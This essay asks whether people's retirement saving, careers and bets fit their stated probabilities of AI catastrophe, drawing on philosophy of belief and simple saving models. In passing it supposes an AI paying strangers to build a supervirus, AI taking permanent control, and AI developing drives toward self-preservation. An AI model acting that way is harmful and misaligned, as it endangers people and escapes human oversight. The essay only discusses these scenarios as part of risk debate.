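# Whether people's career, financial and betting choices match their stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

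## Stated probabilities and what choices could reveal about them

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. In 2026 a podcast host asked him whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and Soares said it looked that way to him. Someone who believes that has an obvious reason to stop saving for retirement. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares had not added to his retirement account for about a decade. Other people state alarming probabilities but go on saving, keep their jobs and turn down large bets. Critics suspect that these people do not mean what they say, while defenders reply that ordinary conduct proves little. The same comparison applies to people who call the danger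 negligible, whose savings and careers may or may not fit their stated probabilities.

### What the number refers to

People who work on AI call such a number a p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts guess because there is little empirical evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer who has given a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers one is reporting a gut feeling.

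The guesses cover almost the whole scale. An estimate counts here as high if it is above 50%, middle if it lies between 5% and 50%, and low if it is below 5%. Soares's is high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a middle one in September 2026. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a low one the same month, telling CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. One person can give a middle estimate for 2036 and a high one for 2100. Hubinger and Huang do not strictly contradict each other, because Huang's estimate covers only the years to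 2030. The computer scientist Yann LeCun set no date when he professed "zero concerns" about human extinction, a phrase from the headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

People also mean different events by "doom". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction, the collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their influence over important decisions, with no realistic way to regain it. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also examines definitions that include outcomes in which humans survive. Even within Anthropic, Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans, while Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years. Newport quotes both in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People.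 This Is Not Okay*. The critic Gary Marcus accepts that extinction may be vanishingly unlikely but thinks an incident that kills 1% of the population is much more likely, so he would need to give a separate probability for each.

Some researchers define the event in advance. *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecasting study that counted extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. A prosperous humanity under permanent AI control would not meet that definition, though it would count as doom for anyone who includes disempowerment. The difference matters for pensions, because extinction would make a pension worthless, but people who had only lost control of their future might still draw one.

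Deadlines slip easily. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030. To see how much that changes, convert each figure into an annual hazard, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year provided it has not happened before. If the hazard *h* stays constant, a probability *p* over *n* years gives

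*h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*).

A 10% probability over ten years is a hazard of about 1% a year. A 10% probability by the end of 2030, a little over four years from Hubinger's post, is about 2.4% a year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean estimate among AI researchers of 14.4% within 100 years. That total is higher than Hubinger's 10%, but spread over a century it comes to roughly 0.16% a year, about a seventh of the rate for 10% over ten years.

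Some statements are also conditional. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a post by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, in which he wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Someone who sees an 80% chance of disaster if anyone builds such a system, and a 50% chance that anyone does, sees a 40% chance of disaster by that route overall. A listener who hears only the 80% figure will expect far more drastic conduct than the 40% estimate supports.

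Survey answers can depend a lot on how the question is worded and who is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that put three differently worded questions to published AI researchers. One set a 100-year limit. The other two had no deadline; one asked about humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the other asked how likely future AI advances in general were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This last question drew a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a close variant of it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper attributes the gap to several likely causes, including who chose to attend, an extra qualifier in the question and the two years between the surveys.

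### Why people look at conduct instead

A stated p(doom) is what economists call cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by stating it, whether it is true or false. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) explains that researchers usually avoid this problem in experiments by paying subjects under a rule that makes an honest report the most profitable one. Nobody pays Hubinger for accuracy, and he could not collect a payment for predicting human extinction if it happened.

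Speakers may also benefit from the probability they state. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as a blunder or as fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Huang said of those who warn of the end of the world that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and suggested that AI companies want relief from existing laws. Huang has a financial interest in his own estimate of zero too, because Nvidia sells the chips the industry runs on. A speaker's motive is therefore not enough to show whether a stated probability is honest. Motive also explains little about the 2023 survey, where each reply was one among thousands and brought the respondent no publicity, yet the average was still far from zero.

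Revealed preference is the method of inferring what people want or believe from what they choose. Suppose a homeowner pays $300 a year to insure a $300,000 house against fire. If she cares only about her average gain or loss, she must put the yearly chance of a fire at 0.1% or more. But if losing the house would ruin her, she might pay the same premium while believing the chance is 0.03%, so an observer can't infer her estimate from the purchase alone.

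That is the identification problem. A choice depends on the person's probability, on what they value, on their constraints and on the options they have, and an observer can work back to the probability only by knowing all the rest. Take a worker who is deciding whether to save $1,000. Let *p* be her probability that a catastrophe makes the money useless before she retires, *C* the enjoyment she gives up by not spending it now, and *V* the good it will do her in old age if no catastrophe comes. She saves if

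(1 − *p*)*V* > *C*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *C*/*V*.

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both put *p* at 50%. Ana has no other provision for old age, so the money would do her three times as much good later as now. Her cutoff is 67%, so she saves. Ben will inherit a house, so the money would do him only one and a half times as much good later. His cutoff is 33%, so he spends. If Ana's estimate rose to 60% and Ben's fell to 40%, she would still save and he would still spend, even though she would be more worried than he was. An observer who sees Ana save can infer only an upper limit on her *p*, and only if they know how she weighs the present against her old age.

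Constraints also make it harder to infer people's beliefs from their choices. Some workers have no money left to save at the end of the month, whatever they expect of AI, and others save without deciding to because their employer pays into a pension automatically.

Career choices are also hard to interpret because they depend on what people think their own actions would achieve. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but kept his job. According to Coxon, the reasoning inside the company was that no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic should get there first. Belief in the danger can therefore lead someone who accepts that reasoning to stay and someone who rejects it to leave. The comparison between the two men is imperfect because Coxon's warning didn't include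 a percentage. Soares, whose stated probability is far higher than Hubinger's, had advised Coxon to consider organizing his coworkers instead of quitting, but later told the podcast he was glad Coxon ignored him.

### Sacrifices and audiences

Some acts, known as costly signals, seem to get around these difficulties. They support a claim because they would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not believe it. Emptying a pension at 40 would seem ruinous to someone who expects to live to 85, but a small loss to someone who expects everyone to be dead in ten years. An act that demands the same sacrifice from believers and non-believers is not evidence of belief, however painful it is.

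A sacrifice supports a stated probability only to the extent that the person loses more than they gain by it, and a public sacrifice can bring large gains. A campaigner who puts the risk at 10%, but thinks that only dramatic conduct will move politicians, has a reason to give up a pension in front of cameras and announce a figure of 60%. Such a campaigner sincerely cares about the cause but misreports their own estimate. The wish to persuade can also lead people to behave conventionally. Someone who hopes to advise ministers may keep a mortgage and a retirement plan because ministers would not listen to a person who lived eccentrically.

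A related difficulty arises in experiments, where paying people for accurate beliefs can distort the choices those beliefs are about. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* considers a subject who answers a question and is then paid for how accurately he predicts whether his answer was correct. If he is unsure of the answer, he may earn more by answering wrongly on purpose, because he can then be certain that he was wrong. Critics who judge forecasters by their pensions give them a similar incentive to distort their choices, so a choice someone made before anyone was watching is better evidence than one made afterwards.

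### How far an act should move an observer

An act is evidence of belief only to the extent that believers and non-believers would act differently. In an example with invented figures, an observer is 80% confident that a speaker sincerely holds a high p(doom). Among sincere believers, 60% save for retirement anyway, for reasons like Ana's, and among insincere speakers 95% do. Out of 100 such speakers, 80 are sincere and 48 of those save, while 20 are insincere and 19 of those save. Sincere speakers therefore make up 48 of the 67 savers, so learning that the speaker saves should lower the observer's confidence from 80% to about 72%.

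If the speaker had not been saving, confidence in their sincerity would have shifted more. Of the same 100 speakers, 32 sincere ones and 1 insincere one do not save, so a non-saver is about 97% likely to be sincere. Not saving is strong evidence in this example because insincere speakers almost never do it. Saving is weak evidence because most speakers of both kinds save. But if 20% of insincere speakers would publicly give up their pensions to get attention, there would be 32 sincere non-savers and 4 insincere ones, and confidence would rise only to 89%.

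A critic may cite the same speaker's mortgage and children's college fund as further evidence, but these choices are rarely independent of the pension. A cautious temperament or a cautious spouse can lead to all three, in which case the second and third add little to the first. If the three were independent and equally strong evidence, together they would bring confidence down to about 50%.

### Sincere, influential, correct

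Arguments about p(doom) and behavior often conflate three questions that need separate evidence: whether people believe the probability they state, whether it guides their choices, and whether it is correct. A smoker, for example, can believe a doctor's accurate estimate of his cancer risk and still keep smoking.

Huang's remark about ulterior reasons concerns sincerity, whereas Shendruk's complaint that a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign" concerns whether anyone has grounds for the figure. A person can sincerely hold a hunch, but hunches make it harder to judge whether choices match stated probabilities. Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Someone who uses it that way may be truly uneasy but have no belief precise enough to use in a savings calculation. In that case, continuing to save and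 stopping would both be consistent with the stated 10%.

Whether a stated probability is correct depends on facts about AI. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. One group sees future AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other sees it as an agent that will develop its own drives towards self-preservation and control. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, so the sizes of the groups are weak evidence of how common each view is. People's financial choices can't settle this disagreement. For example, 20% could be the right probability even if an executive who quoted it to impress a regulator didn't believe it.

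## Three readings of a gap between numbers and conduct

The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI driving humanity extinct in ten years or so. The professor made people laugh as he explained how an AI could use bitcoin to bribe strangers online into creating a supervirus. Afterwards Bloom asked him whether he was saving for his children's education or for retirement, and the professor dodged the questions. Bloom conceded that the answers were none of his business, but guessed that the professor had seen where the questions were leading and did not want to admit that his forecast had not changed how he lived.

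Spread evenly over ten years, 99% is an annual hazard of about 37%. Someone who believed that would think he was more likely than not to be dead within two years, and a college fund for a small child ought to seem absurd to him. Perhaps the professor did not believe his number, or perhaps he believed it and had good reasons to live much as his neighbors did. He may also have sincerely believed it without the belief affecting what he did with his money.

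### The case for disbelief

Bloom's suspicion amounts to an argument with three premises:

- People act on what they believe.
- Someone who believed in near-certain extinction within ten years would save much less, or stop.
- The professor saves as much as he would have saved anyway.

If all these premises are true, the professor does not believe what he told the audience. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject a premise. Defenders who consider the gap only apparent reject the claim about saving, because they think a believer may have good reasons to keep saving. Philosophers who think a sincere belief can fail to affect behavior reject the claim that people act on what they believe. Bloom never learned anything about the professor's actual savings. He inferred them from the professor's silence, but a man who had emptied his pension might also decline to discuss it with a stranger.

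Others make the same complaint, including the economists Bryan Caplan, who has bet money on human survival, and Tyler Cowen, who asks why pessimists do not bet on falling share prices. They have some philosophical support. Ruth Marcus held that believing something is simply acting as if it were so in the right circumstances. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* also recommends an account of belief based on action, and it groups silent judgments with speech, since judging something silently is the inward counterpart of asserting it. If that is right, the professor could not settle the matter by searching his own mind and finding that he agreed with his lecture, because he would only be repeating silently what he had said aloud.

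An invented case in Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* shows the appeal of this view. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and a clever remark surprises her more when a black student makes it. Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet neither quite believes in equality nor quite fails to. But if he had to choose, he would say that she holds the racist belief, because that is what her students and colleagues have to live with. By the same standard, a forecast of AI catastrophe that someone states in public but never acts on would count for little as evidence of what they believe.

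Critics also suggest reasons why people would announce a catastrophe they did not expect. Andrew Ng wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors with regulation, and that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors. Religion News Service quotes the slogan of two other critics, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". It also reports the writer Adam Becker's view that technology experts who invoke apocalyptic scenarios are usually "grifters", though he allows that some of them are sincere. Becker's main complaint, that even the sincere ones feed enthusiasm for AI, could be true whatever they believe.

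Commercial motives fit executives better than they fit a professor on a festival panel, but the professor had an audience to entertain. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) suggests that some people probably enjoy apocalyptic stories without believing them. Social pressure can also lead people to state probabilities they don't believe. In circles where concern about AI is the norm, people who privately think it is nonsense may find it easier to name a percentage their peers would accept than to start an argument. People like this are not necessarily lying deliberately, because they may never have asked themselves whether they expect a catastrophe.

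### The case that the gap is only apparent

People who expect a catastrophe from AI can plan for the futures in which they are alive without being inconsistent, because their plans will help them only in those futures. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the universe will vanish overnight. A sensible person still leaves their savings where they are, because the savings matter only if the universe survives. The same person can also campaign against building universe-vanishing machines, in the hope of raising the chance of survival from 5% to 6%.

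The example is slightly too convenient, though, because if the end comes overnight, there is no time to enjoy the money and nothing is lost by keeping it. If the end is ten years away, a saver gives up ten years of better holidays to provide for an old age that will probably not arrive. By the earlier rule for the worker deciding whether to save $1,000, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% should save if the money will do them about 1.1 times as much good later as now. At 99%, it would have to do them more than a hundred times as much good. Planning for survival is therefore a good reason to save for most people with middle estimates, but a very weak one for Bloom's professor, unless he would have been destitute without his savings.

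Uncertainty about what form the catastrophe will take helps the defenders more. Extinction favors spending now. A gradual loss of human control might come with an enormous economic boom, and the best preparation could then be to save hard and own shares in the growing industries. If rogue AI set off a nuclear war that wrecked the banks but left much of the countryside intact, land and tinned food would be worth more than savings or shares. Someone who spreads a 30% estimate over all three outcomes has reasons to spend, to invest and to stockpile, and these partly cancel out. An observer who sees an ordinary mix of pension, mortgage and holidays can't tell whether that person has thought about it carefully or not at all. This defense is open only to people who are vague about what they fear, so it doesn't help the professor, who had specified extinction.

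The date is uncertain too, and mistakes about it can be expensive. An investor who bets heavily on a collapse between 2028 and 2030 could lose everything if those years bring rapid growth, even if the collapse comes in 2032. A parent who spends the college fund because they expect the world to end before their child turns eighteen could leave the child without that money. Uncertain timing best justifies a gap between numbers and conduct for people who are confident of the outcome but unsure of the date, and is a weaker defense for anyone who has publicly named a decade.

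Custom also affects these choices. A person who expects a normal life can follow the same plan as everyone around them, with a degree, a house and a retirement account. Someone who thinks they may have ten years left has no such plan, so they would have to work out every large decision alone, on poor information, and explain each one to a spouse or an employer. Following the usual plan saves that effort, and it may even be the right choice for someone who doubts they can improve on it.

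Conventional finances can also protect a campaigner's credibility. Suppose a campaigner is asking a foundation for money and the program officer asks whether he has a pension. If he says yes, she may wonder why she should take his forecast seriously. If he says he cashed it in and spent the money because he expects a catastrophe, she may doubt his judgment. The conventional answer probably does less damage, especially among officials and funders who use conformity as a rough test of judgment. A person whose best hope of preventing the catastrophe is to persuade such people therefore has a reason to look ordinary, and the higher their estimate, the stronger the reason.

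A wish to seem respectable explains visible conduct much better than private conduct. Ministers don't know how much a campaigner pays into a retirement account, so that wish gives the campaigner little reason to keep paying. Unusual choices can also impress people. A writer in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* remarks that books and papers about doom are easy to treat as intellectual exercises, but the writer's stomach turned when a friend who put the risk at 10% said he was considering not saving for retirement. Even so, the writer still found it hard to believe that AI seriously threatens humanity. How much credibility someone loses by making unusual choices probably depends a good deal on whether the audience already trusts them.

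Some defenders reject the idea that expecting the end should lead to dramatic conduct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, argues in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* that going mad as the world ends is a cliché from fiction. He writes that an intelligent character would gain nothing by working up their distress into bad decisions that make a better story. How a belief should affect someone's conduct also depends on what they want. According to *The end is nigh and here's why*, Christopher Columbus thought the world had only about 150 years left, and he sailed west partly because he believed God had set tasks to finish first, such as converting everyone to Christianity. Whether he kept working would therefore have revealed little about his views.

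Schwitzgebel sets a limit on these excuses, using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A man who believes the ice is dangerously thin will normally skate warily and warn other skaters. If he gives no warning because the sun is in his eyes and he can't see anyone, his silence does not count against the belief. But if an observer excuses every such failure, calling someone a believer no longer helps predict what they will do. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to refuse an excuse when accepting it would make the generalization about how believers behave useless. By this rule, anyone who gives a high estimate of AI catastrophe and lives conventionally can fairly be asked what they would do differently if their estimate were 1%. A person who has changed careers has an answer. If someone has no answer, each of their excuses may be reasonable, but together they imply that the belief makes no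 difference to how that person acts.

### The case for sincere belief that does not govern conduct

Philosophers disagree about what people believe when they sincerely say one thing but act as if another were true. The texts that follow do not discuss AI forecasts, so applying them to someone who states a high probability of AI catastrophe extends their arguments to a new case.

*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) begins with a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, yet some clutch the wall in terror. Gendler explains that they also have an *alief*, her term for an automatic bundle of perception, feeling and impulse, whose content here is roughly "long way down, get off". Aliefs depend on association and are largely unresponsive to evidence. In one experiment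 she describes, people watched a researcher pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled the bottles themselves. One label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison". People were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from that bottle, even though they knew the label was true.

Visitors to the walkway feel afraid although they believe they are safe. Someone who believes AI is dangerous would have the opposite mismatch, feeling no fear because a chat window on a laptop doesn't look threatening. In an interview with Liron Shapira, who argues publicly that AI may well destroy humanity, the interviewer said that many of the arguments persuaded him but that viscerally he still worried most about nuclear weapons. Gendler's theory fits that remark well, and it would also explain a pension contribution that someone renews every year without thinking.

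Alief does much less to explain a refused bet. Gendler holds that people's considered wagers and overall course of action follow their beliefs, while alief shows in hesitation, shudders and habits. If a man with a high estimate of catastrophe opens a college fund after thinking it over, she would look for the reason in his beliefs and desires. Her account therefore supports the view that people who feel no dread can be sincere, but it also gives some support to critics who point to deliberate financial decisions.

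Gendler contrasts her cases with one from the philosopher H. H. Price, about a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but walks under it without qualms when he is late for a train. Price called this attitude a half-belief, which a person throws off when circumstances change. As the stakes rise, Price's man drops his superstition, whereas Gendler would act on her belief despite her feelings. She says she would cross a glass bridge, shuddering, if her child were in danger on the far side. An observer could tell which of them a pessimist resembles by looking at his largest decisions, such as whether to spend eight years training for a profession that pays off at 50. If he lets the forecast decide that but forgets it when he fills in forms, he is like Gendler on the bridge. If he quotes the forecast in conversation but ignores it when choosing a profession, he has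 a half-belief at most.

Schwitzgebel thinks there is often no yes-or-no answer about what such people really believe. In his view, to believe something is to have a cluster of tendencies, including what one says, how one reasons, what one feels and what surprises one. These tendencies usually occur together. When someone has only some of them, as Juliet does, that person is in between believing and not believing, and an accurate description has to list which tendencies are present. Another of his characters, Kaipeng, is convinced by the Stoics that death is not bad but still trembles on the battlefield.

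Rival philosophers want a more definite verdict, and they would disagree about Bloom's professor too, if he does in fact save. Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman go by considered judgment, so the professor believes the 99% if he reaches that figure after weighing the evidence. David Hunter goes by everyday conduct, so the professor would believe that life will continue and disown that belief when he lectures. Darrell Rowbottom thinks that confidence can change with the setting, so the professor might hold 99% while lecturing and 5% at the bank. Schwitzgebel objects that Rowbottom's view doesn't settle what someone believes while mowing the lawn and thinking about other things. Brie Gertler would probably credit the professor with both beliefs at once.

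If Schwitzgebel is right, we should expect people with high estimates to have mixed tendencies. A person might lose sleep over AI and quit a job over it, yet assume without noticing that there will be grandchildren. He adds that because these tendencies vary in several ways at once, a single number is often a poor measure of how far someone believes something. His earlier *In-Between Believing* (2001) makes a related complaint about Bayesian theories, which describe beliefs as probabilities. This is a problem for both critics and pessimists, since they treat a p(doom) as something a person definitely has. Someone may still need a rough verdict, and *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, also by Schwitzgebel, recommends choosing between definitions of belief by their usefulness when the facts aren't clear-cut. A festival organizer who needs a speaker to defend the 99% can reasonably say that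 the professor believes it, while a bank considering him for a 30-year mortgage might reasonably say that he doesn't.

A different account comes from the study of religion. In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, Van Leeuwen (2014) argues that the word "belief" covers two attitudes. A factual belief, such as that there are almonds in the cupboard, guides action in every setting, supports further inferences and tends to disappear when the evidence goes against it. Religious credence generally lacks these features. It guides people mainly in sacred settings, forms part of their identity, leaves them free to invent further details and depends on the authority of special people. Van Leeuwen cites research on the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their ancestors as present and powerful when they build tombs or interpret dreams, but speak of death as total annihilation in other contexts. He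 also cites a study of people leaving cults. In 71% of cases, a conflict of values, such as discovering that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the final stage of doubt.

Van Leeuwen explains in *Between fakers and fanatics* (2015) that a person can in principle have a religious credence about any subject. Van Leeuwen (2026) applies the idea to political polarization over climate change, where people use claims that should depend on evidence to signal their identity. If someone's high p(doom) were a credence of this kind, they would talk about it at meetings and online but ignore it in their financial decisions. They would freely add vivid details, see doubting the number as disloyal, and give it up more readily after a scandal involving an admired leader than after a surprising experimental result. Someone who moves from 40% to 25% because a safety technique worked better than expected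 is treating the matter as a factual belief. People also invent examples to explain things they factually believe, so vivid details such as the bitcoin and the supervirus prove little on their own.

Neil Levy rejects Van Leeuwen's distinction between religious and factual beliefs, arguing that both shift with how easily they come to mind and how intuitive they seem. Van Leeuwen replies to him in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*. If Levy is right, a forecast that loses its influence outside the conference hall may be an ordinary belief about something remote and counterintuitive.

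Yudkowsky has proposed testing beliefs by what people expect to observe, and the test applies to his fellow pessimists as much as to anyone. His essay *Belief in Belief* borrows Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. They offer to listen for its breathing, then to throw flour in the air to reveal its outline, but he says that it is inaudible and that flour passes through it. Yudkowsky argues that the man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so some part of his mind must accurately picture a garage with no dragon. The man has what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "belief in belief". He thinks it good to believe in the dragon, or likes to see himself as a believer, but he doesn't expect to find one.

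Bloom similarly guessed that the professor ducked the question because he foresaw an embarrassing answer. But the professor could foresee that simply by knowing his own finances, whereas the dragon's owner predicts what visitors will find in the garage, which is the matter in dispute. Applying Yudkowsky's test properly would mean asking pessimists what they expect AI systems to do over the next year or two, before any catastrophe, and seeing whether they commit to predictions that could turn out wrong. Those who do would pass, whatever they have done about their pensions. Those who explain in advance why no event short of extinction could count against them look more like the dragon's owner.

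A simpler explanation for some people may be that they have not thought about what their belief means for their own lives. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, written by someone who expects the worst, observes that a person can correctly believe in doom and try not to think about it, and asks whether that person is any better off than one who doesn't believe. Rivka Galchen, who sat in on a university course called "Are We Doomed?", wondered whether and how its students took in all the talk of AI, dying oceans and nuclear arsenals. A belief will not affect someone's savings until they connect it to the rest of their life, which a question like Bloom's might prompt them to do.

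People who sincerely state a forecast but don't act on it can be in quite different states of mind. The person with a discordant alief fully believes the number. Yudkowsky's dragon owner is honest in that he isn't knowingly deceiving anyone, but he doesn't expect what he predicts, and Bloom could fairly say he had suspected this all along.

### People with low estimates

If we judge pessimists' sincerity by their conduct, we should judge optimists' the same way. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero should accept any bet on survival that pays better than a bank deposit, provided the other side is sure to pay. If they refuse, the reasoning used against Bloom's professor would imply that they privately have some doubt. They would reply that bets are a nuisance, that the other side might default, or that wagering on human extinction is in bad taste. These are good replies, but pessimists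 give the same kind of excuse, and a critic who accepts it from optimists should accept it from them too.

Preparing for disaster is also weaker evidence of a gap than it looks. Suppose a man worth $20 million puts the chance of AI causing a collapse of civilization at 1% and spends $200,000 on a remote shelter. He has spent 1% of his wealth to protect against a 1% risk of losing nearly everything, roughly as a cautious homeowner does with fire insurance. The shelter would also be useful in a pandemic or a nuclear war, and would probably be useless against an AI capable of killing everyone. Building it would contradict his stated probability only if he had put the risk at zero and built the shelter specifically against AI.

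The comparison is still lopsided, because ordinary life already looks like the conduct of someone with a low estimate. A professed optimist who saves for retirement might be acting on a considered forecast, or might be saving out of habit while privately fearing the worst, but nobody asks which because saving seems normal. Critics who look only for mismatches will therefore find them mostly among pessimists, even if the two groups are equally sincere. Pressure to conform can also hide people's real views on both sides. Doubters may tone down their doubts among people who worry about AI, and worriers often tone down their fears around everyone else.

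### Why inconsistency does not refute a forecast

If Bloom had obtained the professor's bank statements and found a large college fund, he would have shown that the fund didn't fit with the professor's 99% estimate, but not which of the two was the mistake. The professor could restore consistency by lowering his estimate or by spending the fund, and only evidence about AI could settle which he should do. Whether an AI could pay people to build a virus depends on what such systems can do and how hard it is to make a virus, not on the professor's savings.

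His conduct can still affect how much weight others should give his word. Suppose a listener who puts the risk at 5% hears the professor and moves to 8% out of respect for his expertise. If she then learns that he was only saying what his audience wanted to hear, she should go back to about 5%. She shouldn't drop to zero, because she has learned nothing that makes the risk less likely than she first thought.

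There is an exception when the speaker knows something that others don't. If an engineer tells the public that a bridge is unsafe but drives her own children across it every day, her driving suggests that she privately thinks it is sound, and her opinion is some evidence that it is. Similarly, evidence that researchers inside an AI company secretly thought the risk was tiny would be a reason to lower one's own estimate. A retirement account is poor evidence of that, because people with a wide range of estimates have good reason to keep one. Private opinions also matter less to a listener who has examined the arguments herself.

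### What would decide between the readings

People disagree partly about what a given belief requires, and much of the dispute comes from treating 10% and 99% alike. Those who say the gap is only apparent have a strong case when someone gives 10% over a decade and pays into a pension, because the pension is a sensible choice at that estimate, but they have a weak case with the professor.

People who disagree about the gap also make different assumptions about how people with high estimates behave. Bloom did not know whether the professor saved, and critics who mention doomers with healthy retirement accounts rarely say how many there are. If most people with high estimates have cut their savings or rearranged their careers, there is less of a gap to explain.

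Finally, they differ over how closely conduct follows belief on subjects other than AI. Shapira puts the chance of a nuclear war that sets humanity back to the Stone Age at 1% a year, or about 26% over 30 years. If people who accept such figures keep paying into 30-year pensions, the behavior of AI pessimists is not unusual. But critics and defenders can interpret the same precedent in opposite ways. *The end is nigh and here's why* reports that 39% of Americans told pollsters in 2022 that they were living in the end times. Most of them evidently kept going to work. *Dreaming of the end of the world* discusses the Millerites, an American movement of the 1840s that expected Christ's imminent return. Thousands of people joined, but there are only a few, largely anecdotal reports of members abandoning their businesses. The essay takes this as a sign that few people really believe in an apocalypse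 without good evidence. Van Leeuwen could say that the Millerites held a sincere religious credence, which one would not expect to affect how they ran their businesses. To choose between these interpretations, a historian would need evidence of the Millerites' beliefs that was independent of how they ran their businesses.

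## How much a given probability should change saving

Bloom asked the professor whether he saved, but the answer would have meant little by itself. A critic who says someone saves too much for their p(doom) must first work out how much a person who fully believed that number should save.

### Extinction risk as impatience

A retirement plan depends on the chance of living to each future year, so a stated probability of extinction must first be converted to an annual risk. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance of extinction over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, a 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year, and a 90% chance over five years is about 37% a year.

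The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, worked out what such a hazard does to the plans of a purely selfish person. Let *m* be the chance of dying from ordinary causes in any year and *M* the chance of human extinction. The person multiplies the satisfaction they expect from spending in year *t* by

[(1 − *m*)(1 − *M*)]^*t*,

which is the chance of being alive to enjoy it. They have no reason to care which of the two risks kills them. Extinction risk therefore works like extra impatience, and someone with a 1% ordinary risk of death and a 6.7% hazard from AI should value each year about 7.6% less than the one before. Standard models of saving already have a place for this. The one in *AI Financial Advice* (2026), which follows people from age 22 to 90 at most, takes yearly death rates from US Social Security tables. A pessimist about AI would only need to raise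 those rates.

The effect of the hazard depends on how impatient people already are. According to Growiec and Prettner, models of whole economies typically assume that people discount the future by about 5% a year, whereas experiments on individuals give an average of 33%, with great uncertainty. A hazard of 0.5% is small beside either figure, and an observer could easily mistake its effect for slight impatience. Adding a hazard of 37% would more than double even the experimental figure.

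### A saver with two periods to live

Suppose a woman has $100,000 to divide between now and old age. Her money earns no interest, and her only reason for impatience is the chance that everyone will be dead before she is old. Let *S* be her chance of survival and *s* the share she saves. Assume that her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what she spends, so that an extra dollar does her twice as much good when she is living on half as much. She then chooses *s* to maximize

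ln(1 − *s*) + *S* ln(*s*).

At the best split, moving one more dollar to old age gains exactly as much as it loses, so 1/(1 − *s*) = *S*/*s*, and the share saved is

*s* = *S*/(1 + *S*).

She saves 50% if she is certain to survive, 47% if her chance of survival is 0.9, 33% if it is 0.5, and 9% if it is 0.1. A 10% chance of extinction therefore reduces her savings from $50,000 to about $47,400, and a 20% chance reduces them to about $44,400.

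A two-period example can't show the effect of a deadline, so consider a 45-year-old who has $1 million to last 40 years, again with no interest and no other income. If satisfaction is logarithmic in spending, the best plan is to make each year's spending proportional to the chance of being alive that year. With no danger from AI, that is $25,000 a year. The table gives first-year spending if the same hazard continues for all 40 years, and if it disappears after the deadline.

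| Chance of extinction | Annual hazard | Share saved in the two-period model | First-year spending, hazard continues | First-year spending, hazard ends at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 10% over 20 years | 0.5% | 47% | $27,700 | $27,000 |
| 50% over 10 years | 6.7% | 33% | $71,400 | $44,500 |
| 90% over 5 years | 37% | 9% | $369,000 | $168,000 |

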